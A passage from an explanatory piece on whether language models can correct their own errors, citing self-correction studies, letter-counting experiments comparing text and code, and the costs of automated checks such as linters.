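In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its answer without test results, tools or other outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that models struggled to improve their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying.

Self-correction can reduce accuracy because a review can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a, repairs a wrong answer with probability r, and damages a right answer with probability d. Its accuracy after the review is:

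a + (1 − a) × r − a × d

The review helps only if it repairs more programs than it damages, which is hard when errors are rare. If 1% of programs contain a mistake and the review repairs half of them, it must damage fewer than about one in 200 correct programs. The self-critique experiment did not have this risk because it included no correct programs.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They compared five models' first answers with their answers after a review. One task, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values can be hard to find, but the model can easily check them by putting them into the formula. Another task was the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The table gives all figures as percentages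 of the whole test.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.25 | 42.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

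On SAT, Claude Haiku repaired about 73% of its wrong answers and damaged none of the right ones. On BBEH, it repaired about 20% of the wrong answers and damaged 38% of the right ones. Across the smaller tasks within BBEH, reviews also tended to help more when answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. (Two language models judged how verifiable the tasks were.)

These results give reason to be less pessimistic than in 2023, but they may overstate the value of reviewing. A review takes at least one extra call to the model, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with other uses of that computation, such as answering several times and taking the most common answer. They also did not test code writing.

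In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that open-weight models often corrected them within the same answer. But a planted error may be easier for a model to detect than one of its own, since the model might not have made that mistake itself.

Strong models may have particular trouble correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li attributes this to the stronger models making deeper errors. A strong model also makes fewer easy mistakes, so a larger share of its errors will be hard ones.

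Very small models may have trouble correcting errors as well as finding them. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model outside information about the correct answer. If the model still cannot improve its work, it is unlikely to do so without that help.

Some brittle errors in code are easier for a model to check by rereading than others. A name clash such as `max = max(values)` is visible in the code, and most models' training data includes many uses of `max` as a built-in. Rereading an import line can't show whether the package is invented, because that depends on what an online index lists. A model may also fail to use evidence that is in the text. For example, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still miscounted its e's.

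### Counting letters in text and in code

A model can check a letter count by spelling the word out, by counting again, or by running a program. The program can be very short:

```python
"strawberry".count("r")    # 3
```

To write this line, the model only has to copy the word. The software running the model turns the tokens back into text and Python counts the characters, so the model does not need information about which letters each token contains.

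In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o how often a letter occurs in a long word and at which positions. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a new version of the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How GPT-4o answered | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 24 | 12 |
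| Step by step, in text only | 71 | 11 |
| Always with a program | 100 | 100 |
| Free to use Code Interpreter | 89 | 89 |

(Code Interpreter is OpenAI's tool for letting a model write and run Python during a conversation.)

Working in text helped greatly in the first test but not in the second, possibly because the second had longer words. Reasoning models did better in text, though o1 reached only 61% in the 2025 test and DeepSeek-R1 only 52%. All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the scores are better evidence about the methods than about current error rates.

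How a model spells the word out also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, keeping a running count helped GPT-4o mini much more when each letter had its own token than when the string was plain.

Simply counting again is a weaker check. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts, each right with probability p. At least two of them are right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If each of three independent attempts has probability p of being correct, the probability that at least two are correct is about 0.80 at p = 0.71 but only about 0.15 at p = 0.24. Repeating a question therefore helps when the model is usually right, but can reinforce a wrong answer when it is usually wrong. Attempts in the same conversation are not independent, because the model reads its earlier answers. When Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reconsider their answers, average scores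 over 14 tasks fell for methods that relied mostly on text and rose for those that relied mostly on code, because running the code gave the models new information that rereading did not.

A program can also give a wrong answer. `"Rare error".count("r")` returns 4 because it ignores the capital R. And a model may do the counting itself and only write the result as code:

```python
positions = [3, 8]
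print(len(positions))    # 2
```

This program runs without errors, but it contains the same mistake about "strawberry" that the model would have made in text. The researchers found similar code in arithmetic puzzles, where models wrote programs that stated their guesses instead of searching for a solution. *CodeSteer* therefore includes a checker that looks for loops, searches and other signs that a program computes its answer.

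### When a system decides to check

GPT-4o answered 100% of the letter questions correctly when it had to write a program, but 89% when it could choose whether to write one. The difference comes at least partly from that choice, and multiplication shows the same pattern more clearly. With Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. It made its mistakes on problems between these sizes, which it tried to solve in text but could not reliably do that way. It scored 84% overall, while GPT-4o-mini, which used code more readily, scored 100%.

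Asking a model to rate its own confidence does not solve this, because a model that overestimates its ability to count will also see too little need for a check. In another experiment in the 2024 paper, models rated how well they would do with text and with code, then used the method they had rated higher. GPT-4o-mini scored 51% on the letter task this way, compared with 100% when it had to use code.

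Requiring a model to use code can also lower its accuracy. On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 90% when given the question alone and 64% when it had to answer with code. One question described a day in 2020 and asked for the date a year earlier. A program written for it used the current date from the computer's clock instead of the day described in the question.

A separate model can choose between text and code. *CodeSteer* trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to guide GPT-4o. The smaller model first recommends text or code, then reviews each answer and can prompt GPT-4o for another attempt, which may include a program that checks the previous result. This raised GPT-4o's average score on 37 tasks from 53.3 to 86.4. With this guidance, GPT-4o scored 96% on the letter task, which was not used in training, but always writing a program would have done slightly better.

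Software can often check generated code automatically instead of leaving the model to decide whether to check it. It can run a linter and the tests on every program, as the system for writing PDE solvers did with its test program, even when the model has high confidence that the code is correct.

However, every check adds computing time. Running Pylint requires no call to a language model, but Blyth and colleagues' repair loop makes up to ten calls after the first draft. In the 2024 comparison, the method with the best average score answered in both text and code and combined the results. This used more tokens and time than a single answer.

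People's time can cost more than the computation. Suppose, using invented figures, that an overwritten built-in breaks 0.5% of programs and each case takes 20 minutes to debug. A linter that catches every case saves an average of six seconds per program. If it also warns about harmless code in 10% of programs, and someone spends a minute on each warning, checking those warnings takes an average of six seconds per program and cancels the saving. A team could send the warnings to a model first and rerun the tests after each repair, so that a person has to look only at the remaining cases.
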